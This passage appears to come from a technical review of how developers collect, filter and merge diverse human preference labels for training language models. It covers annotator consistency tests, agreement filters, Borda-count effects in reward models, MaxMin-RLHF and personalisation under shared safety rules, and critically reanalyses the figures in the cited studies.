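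The "human" labels in these policy experiments were synthetic. The personas and their preferences come from Roleplay, a dataset in which a model labelled the responses. The 75–86% therefore shows how well a fifth of one model's labels can substitute for the full set, and it is not yet known whether the figure would hold for people. *FSPO* (2025), the source of Roleplay, also tested its own training method with real participants, who labelled pairs themselves and then compared new answers. Ding and colleagues tested written answers once, with 13 human raters who judged how well the answers suited the personas rather than the raters themselves.

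They did test the selection step on real people, using survey answers from 3,130 Americans. Their method again had the highest average utility, at 58 to 60 after collecting 20% of the answers, compared with 42 to 44 before collecting any. But these questions had three to five options, and giving every option the same probability would score 60 to 67 without collecting any answers. The small model making the predictions was evidently confident and often wrong about real respondents, although it had done better than equal probabilities on the synthetic personas.

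The method can also miss people whose preferences every model predicts wrongly in the same way. If the small model and the three larger ones all give a 95% chance that Ben wants the secular reply, the estimated error is about 0.05. If Ben actually wants the prayer, the true error is 0.90, but the low estimate makes the method unlikely to ask him. This is most likely to happen to people with unusual preferences.

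One precaution is to spend part of the budget on having every person label randomly chosen comparisons, which reveals errors that the models share. Twenty such labels from Ben would measure the simulation's accuracy for him only to within about 20 percentage points. That is enough to detect a gross failure for one person, and pooling labels across people would give a more precise figure for a group.

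## Telling a stable preference from an unstable answer

Human labels can correct a simulated annotator only if they record what the person prefers. Developers often check this by comparing each annotator with the others, but that check fails when the aim is to collect conflicting preferences. Suppose 100 people compare short answers with detailed ones. Eighty prefer short answers, 15 prefer detailed ones and five click at random. The random clickers agree with the majority about half the time and the 15 who prefer detail never do, so any agreement cutoff that removes the clickers also removes those 15.

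### What agreement filters remove

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested such filters on DICES-350 and on a survey of crowdworkers about their work. The datasets' creators had already marked 19 of 123 participants in DICES-350 and 40 of 207 in the survey as spammers. The researchers scored everyone with three common methods. The first averages a person's agreement with each of the others. CrowdTruth is similar but adjusts for ambiguous items. MACE estimates how often a person gives the correct answer instead of following a spamming habit, so it assumes that every item has a correct answer.

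On DICES-350, a developer who removed nobody would classify 85% of participants correctly. Simple agreement and MACE beat this only when they removed few people, and they did best when they removed the lowest-scoring 2–4%. In the survey, no method beat removing nobody. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators this way. When more were removed, the average ratings drifted away from those of the genuine participants.

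Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and the spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who calls every conversation safe agrees with the majority whenever the majority says "safe", so they can easily score higher than a thoughtful dissenter.

*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that estimates a separate answer for each group of annotators, so it doesn't treat a minority's shared view as spam. The model's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, and were about equally accurate for majority and minority members. But the model could still rate someone as unreliable if their views are unusual for their group.

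### Four kinds of answer

Even a conscientious annotator can give an answer that means little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research going back to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were almost unrelated. The paper distinguishes four kinds of answer and proposes tests that compare each person only with themselves.

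| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but has to answer | Repeat the item in a later session |
| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask again in different words with the same meaning |
| Measurement artefact | The person is confused, rushing or misusing the scale | Change the order of the options |
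| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may be unsettled | Check that it passes the other tests and fits the person's answers to related items |

For the first three tests, an annotator's consistency is the share of items on which the two answers match:

$$C_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,c_1) - r_a(x,c_2)| \le t\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of items that annotator $a$ judged under two conditions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, such as two dates or two wordings. The tolerance $t$ is 15 points on a 100-point scale. For a choice between two responses, a match means making the same choice both times, so someone who clicks at random scores about 0.5. The test across related items uses a correlation instead, to check, for example, whether people who want a religious reply about grief also want one about a wedding.

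The tests separate the four kinds of answer less neatly than the table suggests. A person with no opinion and a person who forms a new opinion each time will both fail a repeat test. Rewording is also awkward for preference data, because people's preferences are often about the wording of a response. It is safer to reword the question to the annotator and leave the responses unchanged.

All these tests miss people who understand the question differently. Suppose the instructions ask which reply to a grieving user is more helpful. Ana takes "helpful" to mean practical and always picks the list of counselling services, while Ben takes it to mean comforting and always picks the prayer. Both will answer consistently when asked again, even though they might choose the same reply for themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or looking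 for items that groups answer differently even when their answers to related items match. If the misunderstanding is the only difference, the developer should fix the instructions, since a personalised model would otherwise learn two definitions of "helpful".

### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. They found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

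| Set of pairs | Pairs | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, main result | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PRISM, appendix | 43,933 | 24,138 (54.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. This looks odd next to the pooled rate of 19.9%, and it almost certainly comes from the larger set in the appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold. The reported average gap of 23.7 points seems to come from that set too, because if 80% of the gaps were below 15 points, the rest would have to average more than 60.

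The paper doesn't explain why one set is 64 times the size of the other, but PRISM's structure suggests a reason. Its 8,011 conversations began with nearly four responses each, which makes roughly 42,000 pairs of different responses to the same opening prompt. The larger set is about that size and includes 1,396 people, probably far more than asked the same thing twice. If most of its pairs come from these opening prompts, the 54.9% and the 56.4% mainly show that people liked one response better than another. The 19.9% is more reliable, but it has a milder form of the same problem, since only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses.

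The PluriHarms figure also overstates how often people contradict themselves. It rests on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected people to score the two prompts differently in four of those pairs. In one of the four, the second prompt asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings, the person rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected.

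The three remaining pairs are better evidence. The researchers judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent, yet 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points between the two prompts, and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. On average, people rated the first version 15 points higher, so either the wording affected many people's scores or the two prompts were not quite equivalent. One researcher judged equivalence for all seven pairs.

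### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

To find out why scores in PRISM were inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases in which the same person had given clearly different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. In one case, someone wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 at different times.

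| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but the table partly reflects how they sorted the cases. All 44 cases had failed the same test, so the researchers sorted them by content. They used "non-attitude" mainly where they could think of no plausible preference, which made a greeting very likely to be placed in that category. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

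The greeting's scores may also have varied because PRISM's participants scored up to four opening responses side by side. Someone using the slider to rank the responses on screen could give "Hi there!" 100 next to three clumsy replies and 10 next to three warmer ones, and still be consistent.

Some of the other examples may not be repeats over time. In one, a participant thanked the model for advice, and a reply about "better investing your money" received both 100 and 50. The same exchange is unlikely to have happened word for word in two conversations. But after the first turn, PRISM's two responses came from the same model and could sometimes be identical, so the participant may have scored two copies on one screen. Scoring them differently would still be strange, but it would be weak evidence about whether preferences last.

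The 44 cases also can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Someone who never chose a tie and departed from their usual choice one time in five would also be expected to repeat their answer 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). With ten people the figure is rough, but it suggests that a single choice is an unreliable guide to a person's taste, especially when the preference is slight.

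### What happens after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency by dividing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by how much they would vary in random groups of that person's scores. A low ratio means that the person gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

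But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. On self-harm, someone who gives 10 to a question about avoiding risks and 95 to a request for methods will look inconsistent, but may be reading more carefully than someone who looks consistent because they give 90 to anything that mentions the topic.

This matters because the filter favours one side of the disagreement. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and a person's inconsistency correlated with their average rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. Another possibility is that people who judge case by case find fewer things harmful. The filter would then remove a point of view, just as an agreement filter does.

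The 18.6% seems to combine two results. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so these changes total 18.7%. A developer might keep only the more consistent half, which changed about 11% of verdicts. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would change if the panels came from a random half. Some would, because the majority on a closely split prompt can easily switch. The researchers also leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

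### Inattention and noise as explanations

The simplest objection is that these annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content, but they give no separate figures for those people. The link with content in PRISM also depends on the researchers' own classification. The reactor prompts are stronger evidence, because random carelessness would not make one version score 15 points higher on average.

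Another objection is that existing models already allow for noise, for example by estimating how erratic each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference and that training on it can be reasonable. They answer that a single noise model would treat this person the same as someone who has no opinion or who reacts to the order of the options. This is another reason to collect repeated answers and vary the order. Their other answer, that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness, is weaker because of how they measured it.

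Developers can't avoid inconsistent answers by screening annotators in advance. Demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent people were, and there was no distinct group of bad annotators.

### Attention tests, training and audits

The quality checks in Community Alignment mostly avoid comparing people's tastes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had every annotator complete ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, the responses to a request for a school science essay might be an essay, a recipe, a joke and an offer to book a cruise. Even annotators with minority preferences would not sincerely prefer the cruise offer, so a wrong answer shows carelessness rather than a difference in values.

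The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests. They organised annotators into groups of 500, and a group could start the main work only after passing at least 85% of its tests. If the tests were spread evenly, each person saw about one, so the two-failure rule could have caught only people who saw more than one. Someone clicking at random would also have a one-in-four chance of passing each test. The researchers don't mention any attention tests during the main collection, when people are more likely to get bored.

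Auditors also read the annotators' written reasons and graded them high, medium or low quality. During training, at least 85% of the reasons had to be medium or better. In the main phase, the researchers asked for reasons on 28% of annotations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted the same text or appeared to use AI. Across all the checks, they removed more than 350 people.

Annotators in every country had to write in English so that the auditors could read their reasons. A Portuguese speaker may choose carefully but give little detail when explaining the choice in English. Auditors should therefore grade whether a reason refers to the responses, and ignore how well it is written or whether they agree with it.

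### Answers written by AI

Written reasons are useful evidence only if the annotator wrote them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites an online survey in which 34% of participants admitted using a language model, and an estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's crowdwork site used one for a summarising task. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) classified 30.55% of responses in surveys after 2022 as AI-written. The detectors were language models, so the figure includes their mistakes.

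Researchers often rely on their own judgement to spot AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported such answers. The most common sign was an AI-like style, and only five researchers used detection software. Six kept the answers without special treatment. *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites evidence that people are only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written text, so judging by style will miss a lot of it and wrongly flag some honest annotators.

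These figures cover text and don't measure how often people let a model choose between responses. An annotator may choose sincerely and then use AI to put the reason into better English. A developer who suspects this could discard the written reasons and test the choices separately.

### Whether AI suggestions shrink disagreement

Sometimes the developer provides the AI, through a labelling tool that suggests answers for the annotator to accept or correct. This saves time but may pull everyone towards the model's answer. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tested for this pull with surveillance videos. Eighteen annotators marked when events began and ended, and labelled them as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos with suggestions and five without, for 180 sessions in total.

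Suggestions reduced the average time by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146. Annotators also agreed with each other more, while the variety of labels, measured as entropy, hardly changed. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly standardised the timing of events, though they don't rule out subtler effects on the labels.

The entropy figure is weak evidence that disagreement survived, because it pools all the labels that annotators gave to different parts of a video. Suppose the model labels the first half normal and the second half abnormal, and every annotator copies it. The pooled labels are then half normal and half abnormal, as they would be if annotators had been evenly split over every moment. A better measure would compare different annotators' labels for the same moment.

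This study did not test choices between chatbot responses, where a suggestion could easily do more harm. If the interface marks one reply as recommended, an annotator who slightly prefers the other has little reason to resist. A developer who wants to record conflicting preferences should hide any model's opinion until the person has chosen.

### A procedure that ignores the majority

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person for a reliable estimate. To meet both targets, each person must judge at least about 190 items. At the same rate, Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons per person would give three to five repeats, which is enough to estimate consistency across the whole pool but far too few to estimate it for one person.

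Even 20 repeats leave a difficult choice. Suppose an ordinary annotator repeats a choice 68% of the time, as in the three-day retest, and a random clicker 50%. Removing everyone with fewer than 14 matches would catch 94% of the clickers, along with 47% of ordinary annotators. Removing only those with 10 or fewer would catch 59% of the clickers and 7% of the others. Repeats therefore work better in combination with other checks:

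1. Ask which response the person would rather receive, instead of which is more "helpful". Offer "no preference" and "can't judge", and don't penalise people for using them.
2. Include tests with only one relevant response, in training and throughout the main work.
3. Repeat some comparisons in a later session, or at least 20 items later, with the order reversed.
4. Show a few pairs of identical responses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two responses were, 46 of 48 such checks received the top score. In preference data, the expected answer is "no preference".
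5. Record times and click positions. Always choosing the left-hand response is suspicious when the order is random, but always choosing the shortest may be a genuine taste.
6. Remove a person only after they fail at least two different kinds of check, and have someone review the case without seeing how other people voted.
7. If many people contradict themselves on the same item, suspect the item. Drop it or rewrite it, and keep the people.
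8. Keep the removed labels in a separate file with the reason for each removal. If most of the people removed wanted religious replies, for example, the developer can then find out which check is responsible.

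## Merging labels or keeping them apart in training

After the quality checks, a developer has to decide whether to train on everyone's labels together. Merging them can let the majority outvote a minority, and it can also make a model favour an answer that most people rank below another one.

Suppose 55% of annotators like brevity. They rank a short answer (A) first, a detailed one (B) second and a very long one (C) last. The other 45% like detail and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins if annotators compare every pair equally often.

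| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B, detailed | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C, very long | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A majority ranks A first, but B wins the most comparisons overall. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons therefore scores B about 0.53 above A and predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. If the developer removes C, which nobody ranks first, A scores highest.

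Ranking options by their total wins is called the Borda count, after a voting method. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that pooled preference learning ranks responses this way, and Shirali and colleagues restate the result for DPO. This happens because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. A higher score always gives a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must be in the same order as the observed win rates.

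The average depends on which other responses a response is compared with. If the developer draws both responses in each pair from a pool where A and B are equally common, B ranks first once C makes up more than 10% of the pool. So a developer can change the winner by generating more long answers, even with the same annotators, and collecting more labels from the same pool won't change it back. Shirali and colleagues could change the ranking this way on 306 Pew survey questions, and the top option also changed on 136 of them. Deliberately varying the candidates helps annotators show what they want, but it also changes the mix of responses in the pool.

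Fitting the two camps separately avoids the problem. The first camp gets A and the second gets B, no matter how many long answers the developer adds.

### How reward models treat divided pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how reward models handle pairs on which annotators disagree. They trained some models on the majority's label and others on every annotator's label, then looked at the gap between the scores of the two responses. One type of model learned to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings directly. Trained on merged ratings, it produced these average gaps:

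| Annotators' judgement of the pair | Average gap in score |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Significant preferences in both directions | 1.34 |
| Any diverging preferences | 1.22 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

Training on these scores would reward a language model almost as much for taking a side on a divisive question as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

Training on every label didn't solve this, because it made the Bradley-Terry models less confident on all kinds of pairs. On MultiPref, the average predicted chance that the higher-scoring response would win fell from 79% to 67% where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% where most called a tie.

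In principle, a single score can represent an even split as a gap of zero. These models were also poor at predicting preferences in general, with 65–68% accuracy on individual labels. The finding is therefore good evidence about reward models as developers usually train them, but it doesn't prove that a single score must hide a split.

The researchers then tested whether a small gap could at least indicate that people disagree. They used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The single-score models, including two large public reward models, got 0.40 to 0.49, so their gaps were useless for this purpose.

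### Predicting a spread of scores

The alternative that Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose is to predict how widely people's scores vary. Their model gives each response a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two responses then has a mean of $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and a variance of

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ allows for the fact that people tend to judge similar responses alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares match the annotators' labels.

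This separates a group of people who are indifferent from a group who disagree, which a Bradley-Terry gap can't do. For example, two response pairs can both have a mean difference of zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, about 90% of people should call the pair a tie. If it is 2, only 20% should call it a tie, while 23% should significantly prefer one response and 23% the other.

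The second version, which the team used to rank WildBench prompts, predicts what share of annotators will give each score from 1 to 5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Share giving each score | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

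The best version for each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 over the best Bradley-Terry model the team trained, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a developer who discarded every pair the model flagged would also lose many pairs that people agreed on.

This approach needs several labels per pair for training. The trained model can then flag likely disagreement on pairs that only one person has labelled, which costs much less than paying several people to label every pair. But it predicts only whether people will disagree, not who prefers which response.

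### Five ways to merge the same ratings

Ali and colleagues compared merging methods by preparing five versions of their participants' toxicity ratings. They then trained and scored models on each version, using the same procedure as in their test of rating scales.

| Treatment of the ratings | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them and round to the nearest point | 0.229 |
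| Take the most common rating, breaking ties at random | 0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement between ratings is useful information and that discarding it weakens alignment.

The result for averaging counts against this explanation. Averaging leaves one rating per response, as majority voting does, and hides who disagreed with whom. Yet it achieved 95% of the reduction, and the researchers describe the two methods as comparable.

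A simpler explanation is that both methods use all the ratings to estimate something people partly agree on. Agreement on toxicity was about 0.38 among both women and men. If we treat that as the reliability of one rating, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of three gives

$$\frac{3 \times 0.38}{1 + 2 \times 0.38} \approx 0.65$$

so averaging removes a lot of noise. A majority vote among three people on a five-point scale does much less. If they chose ratings at random, all three would differ 48% of the time, and the "majority" would then be one person's rating picked by chance. That fits the small gap between majority voting and keeping a single rating.

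The methods also train on different amounts of data. Raters gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 responses. Averaging, voting and picking one rater each leave at most 1,761 ratings. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, so the consensus version keeps only about 260. Its poor result may be due more to the small dataset than to the use of consensus. A fairer test would give every method the same number of training pairs.

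The experiment is a good reason to avoid majority votes on fine-grained ratings. Like the test of rating scales, though, it measured only average toxicity, so it doesn't show whether a model learned to serve people who disagree with each other.

### Merging two qualities

Developers also merge labels when they want one model to satisfy several criteria. Ali and colleagues pooled comparisons based on toxicity with comparisons based on emotional awareness. These criteria can conflict, since participants judged that 21% of the responses they found emotionally aware were also toxic. The same response can therefore be preferred in one comparison and rejected in another, as if two people had disagreed.

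| Training | Fall in toxicity | Gain in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on toxicity alone | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| DPO on both | 0.159 | 0.084 |
| GRPO on both | 0.020 | 0.029 |

Adding the second quality reduced DPO's effect on toxicity by about a third. It did not clearly improve emotional awareness either, as the difference between 0.068 and 0.084 was not statistically significant.

DPO did far better than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The gap may reflect the setup as much as the method. DPO trains directly on responses that people rated, whereas GRPO scores unrated answers that the model has just written, so its success depends on how well the ratings carry over to new text. The comparison also covers only models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

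### What separate treatment needs from the data

A developer has to link each label to a user or group to serve people who want different things. Xie and colleagues divide training methods into those that store separate parameters for each user and those that train one model to adapt to information about the user. The table sorts the main options by the data they need.

| Approach | What the developer trains | What the data must contain |
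|---|---|---|
| Past choices as input | One model that reads a user's earlier choices before it answers | Linked histories, long enough to keep some later choices for the model to predict |
| Shared components | A few scores common to everyone, with a set of weights for each user | Linked choices between responses that differ on every component |
| Group models | A separate model or set of parameters for each group | Known groups, or enough linked choices to infer them, and enough people in each |
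| Worst-served group first | One model for everybody | The same as for group models, plus a way to compare how well the model serves each group |

Including a user's past choices in the model's input suits new users, because the model can use each choice as soon as they make it. But the input can hold only a limited amount, and the model must be trained to predict a person's later choices from their earlier ones. PRISM provides little training data for this, since its median participant made 19 comparisons, mostly between similar responses.

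With shared components, a user's score for a response is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y,u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ measures one quality, such as brevity or warmth, and $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ cares about it. The developer can learn the qualities from everyone's comparisons, which leaves only $K$ weights to estimate for a new user. Weights can be negative, so the same component also works for users who dislike that quality.

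Separate parameters for each user can capture tastes that no combination of shared components would fit. These parameters might be a small add-on to the language model or one layer of a shared network. However, the developer has to train them for each new user, and a few choices are rarely enough data. Training a model for each group of users is a compromise, because a group model has more data than a personal one but gives all its members the same answer. Even if the developer merges parameters, as in *Personalized Soups*, they still need data that shows which criteria a user holds.

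Xie and colleagues also note that models which adapt to personas or stated preferences need users to supply them, and that diverse personas are hard to collect.

### Protecting the worst-served group

A developer may need one model for everybody, for example because the system won't know who is using it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training that model for whichever group it currently serves worst. Their method works as follows:

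1. Start with one reward model for each group the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best explains all of that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' choices, and repeat until the groups settle.
4. Train the language model by reinforcement learning, and at each step improve it for the group whose average score is lowest.

If $F_u(\pi)$ is the average score that group $u$'s reward model gives to the answers of language model $\pi$, the aim is

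$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ F_u(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second step is impossible with anonymous labels, because it looks at all of one person's choices together.

The researchers tested the method on users simulated by GPT-4, using the opposed criteria from *Personalized Soups*. They first trained a single reward model on the pooled feedback of two opposed groups. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

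They then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the starting model. These are the average win rates over three pairs of opposed criteria:

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal numbers | 55% | 53% |
| One reward model, first group ten times larger | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

For the second group, the first row is the fairer comparison because the method learned its groups from equal numbers of each kind of user. The method's advantage over that row is 4 percentage points, rather than 12. Each average covers only 150 answers, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

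It is also odd that both groups preferred the new model to the old one, since one group wanted simpler answers and the other wanted more technical ones. The model may have improved in ways that both groups valued, or learned to give simple answers to some prompts and technical answers to others.

The method makes more sense when groups care about different qualities that one answer can combine. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while Chakraborty and colleagues' method produced short, positive ones.

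Shirali and colleagues raise the deeper objection that choices don't determine which group is worst off. Suppose one group gives a short answer 3 points and a detailed one 1 point, while another group gives them 0 and 1. The lowest score is 0 for the short answer and 1 for the detailed one, so the method picks the detailed answer. Now add 10 to both of the second group's scores. Its predicted choices stay the same, because they depend only on the gap between the two scores. But the lowest scores become 3 for the short answer and 1 for the detailed one, so the method picks the short answer.

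The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores avoids this problem. A developer who still wants to protect the worst-served group could measure each group's score as an improvement over the original model. This gives a definite answer, but who counts as badly served then depends partly on the choice of baseline.

### Gains on PRISM and Community Alignment

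Personalisation has shown only small measured benefits on real preference data. When PRISM's participants returned for PRISM-X, they liked a personalised model only marginally more than one trained on everyone's choices. Their own earlier choices were part of the training data, so this was an easier test than personalising for people whose choices were not.

*MixDPO* has produced larger gains without personalising. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed strength $\beta$ for every comparison, whereas *MixDPO* lets the strength vary and learns its distribution, which is either log-normal or gamma. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of a model before preference training.

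| Dataset | Language model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51% | 60% | 62% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 71% | 71% | 68% |

Only three of these eight differences from DPO are statistically significant, namely both PRISM results for Pythia and the 48% on Community Alignment. The gamma version did worse than DPO on HH by 11 points with one model and 17 with the other.

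The method assumes that everyone prefers the same answer and only the strength of that preference varies. If the model scores the short answer higher, it predicts that every user is more likely than not to choose it, whatever their $\beta$. It can represent users who barely care which answer they get, but not users who prefer the long one. The judge also assessed which answer was better in general, so a higher win rate doesn't show that individual users got what they wanted.

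For a personalised model, the most useful test would leave some people out of training. The developer would show the model a new user's first few choices, have it predict the later ones, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on everyone's labels together. Neither PRISM-X nor *MixDPO* provides this comparison, since the first tested returning participants and the second doesn't report separate results for new people.

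An average over new users would still hide the people a model predicts badly. *MixDPO* broke down the results of ordinary DPO by education, measuring how much more probable the trained model made the preferred response than the rejected one. On both datasets, this margin tended to be smaller for groups that had supplied fewer comparisons.

People with unusual opinions are also at a disadvantage, because algorithms predict their ratings less accurately. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that when an annotator's disagreement with others was one standard deviation above average, the squared prediction error was about 0.025 higher on ratings scaled from 0 to 1, equivalent to about 0.4 on a five-point scale. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

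They suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models could write guidelines that increase agreement, but for personalised alignment that would only hide unusual preferences. It is better to report accuracy separately for the worst-predicted tenth of users and for comparisons where a user disagrees with the majority.

### Preferences a model should not follow

A model that predicted everyone's preferences perfectly would also learn some that it shouldn't act on. One prompt that Ali and colleagues used asks why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid, and the response gives reasons instead of questioning the premise. Some users may find this response helpful, but a model that adapted to them would produce more insults about other people, who have no say in the matter.

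Shirali and colleagues suggest that one policy for everybody may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. To personalise within common safety rules, as Gârbacea proposes, a developer can choose the response with the highest personal score among those that meet a shared standard:

$$\max_{y}\ r(x,y,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x,y) \ge t$$

Here $s$ scores truth and safety in the same way for every user, and $t$ is the minimum. The developer also has to separate the two kinds of preference in the data. If someone picks a response that contains a false statement, the developer should use the comparison to train $s$ after an expert has checked it, and should keep it out of that person's history. Otherwise the model may learn that this user likes falsehoods, when the user only liked the tone.

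The shared standard brings back the problem of merging, because people disagree about safety too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention a possible policy of refusing whenever anyone thinks the model should. Under this policy, the more people the developer asks, the more often the model will refuse. If 5% of people object to a request, a panel of four will include an objector 19% of the time, and a panel of 100 will include one 99% of the time. Setting a minimum share of objectors avoids this, but somebody has to choose the share.

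Evaluation can undermine such a policy after a developer adopts it. The same team asked a model to judge pairs from MultiPref in which annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse. The judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant. A developer who has chosen caution or clarifying questions should test for that behaviour directly rather than rely on a general judge.

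Experts are well placed to judge whether a statement is true or an instruction is dangerous, but they have less authority over what counts as insulting, a question on which the groups in Ali and colleagues' study differed. Ali and colleagues want technical experts to support public participation rather than replace it, and they recommend regular audits of which groups dominate the data. They also argue that including more perspectives makes models safer. Their merging experiment supports this only weakly, since averaging everyone's ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them apart. But people affected by a rule have a claim to be heard whether or not including them lowers a toxicity score.

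For now, the company that trains the model usually makes these decisions, often without describing them. Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine preferences as a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might reasonably give extra weight to disadvantaged people. They also warn against treating a trained model as a statement of what the population wants. To learn which requests the public thinks a model should refuse, a company should ask people directly, and publish both the answer and the rule it adopts.
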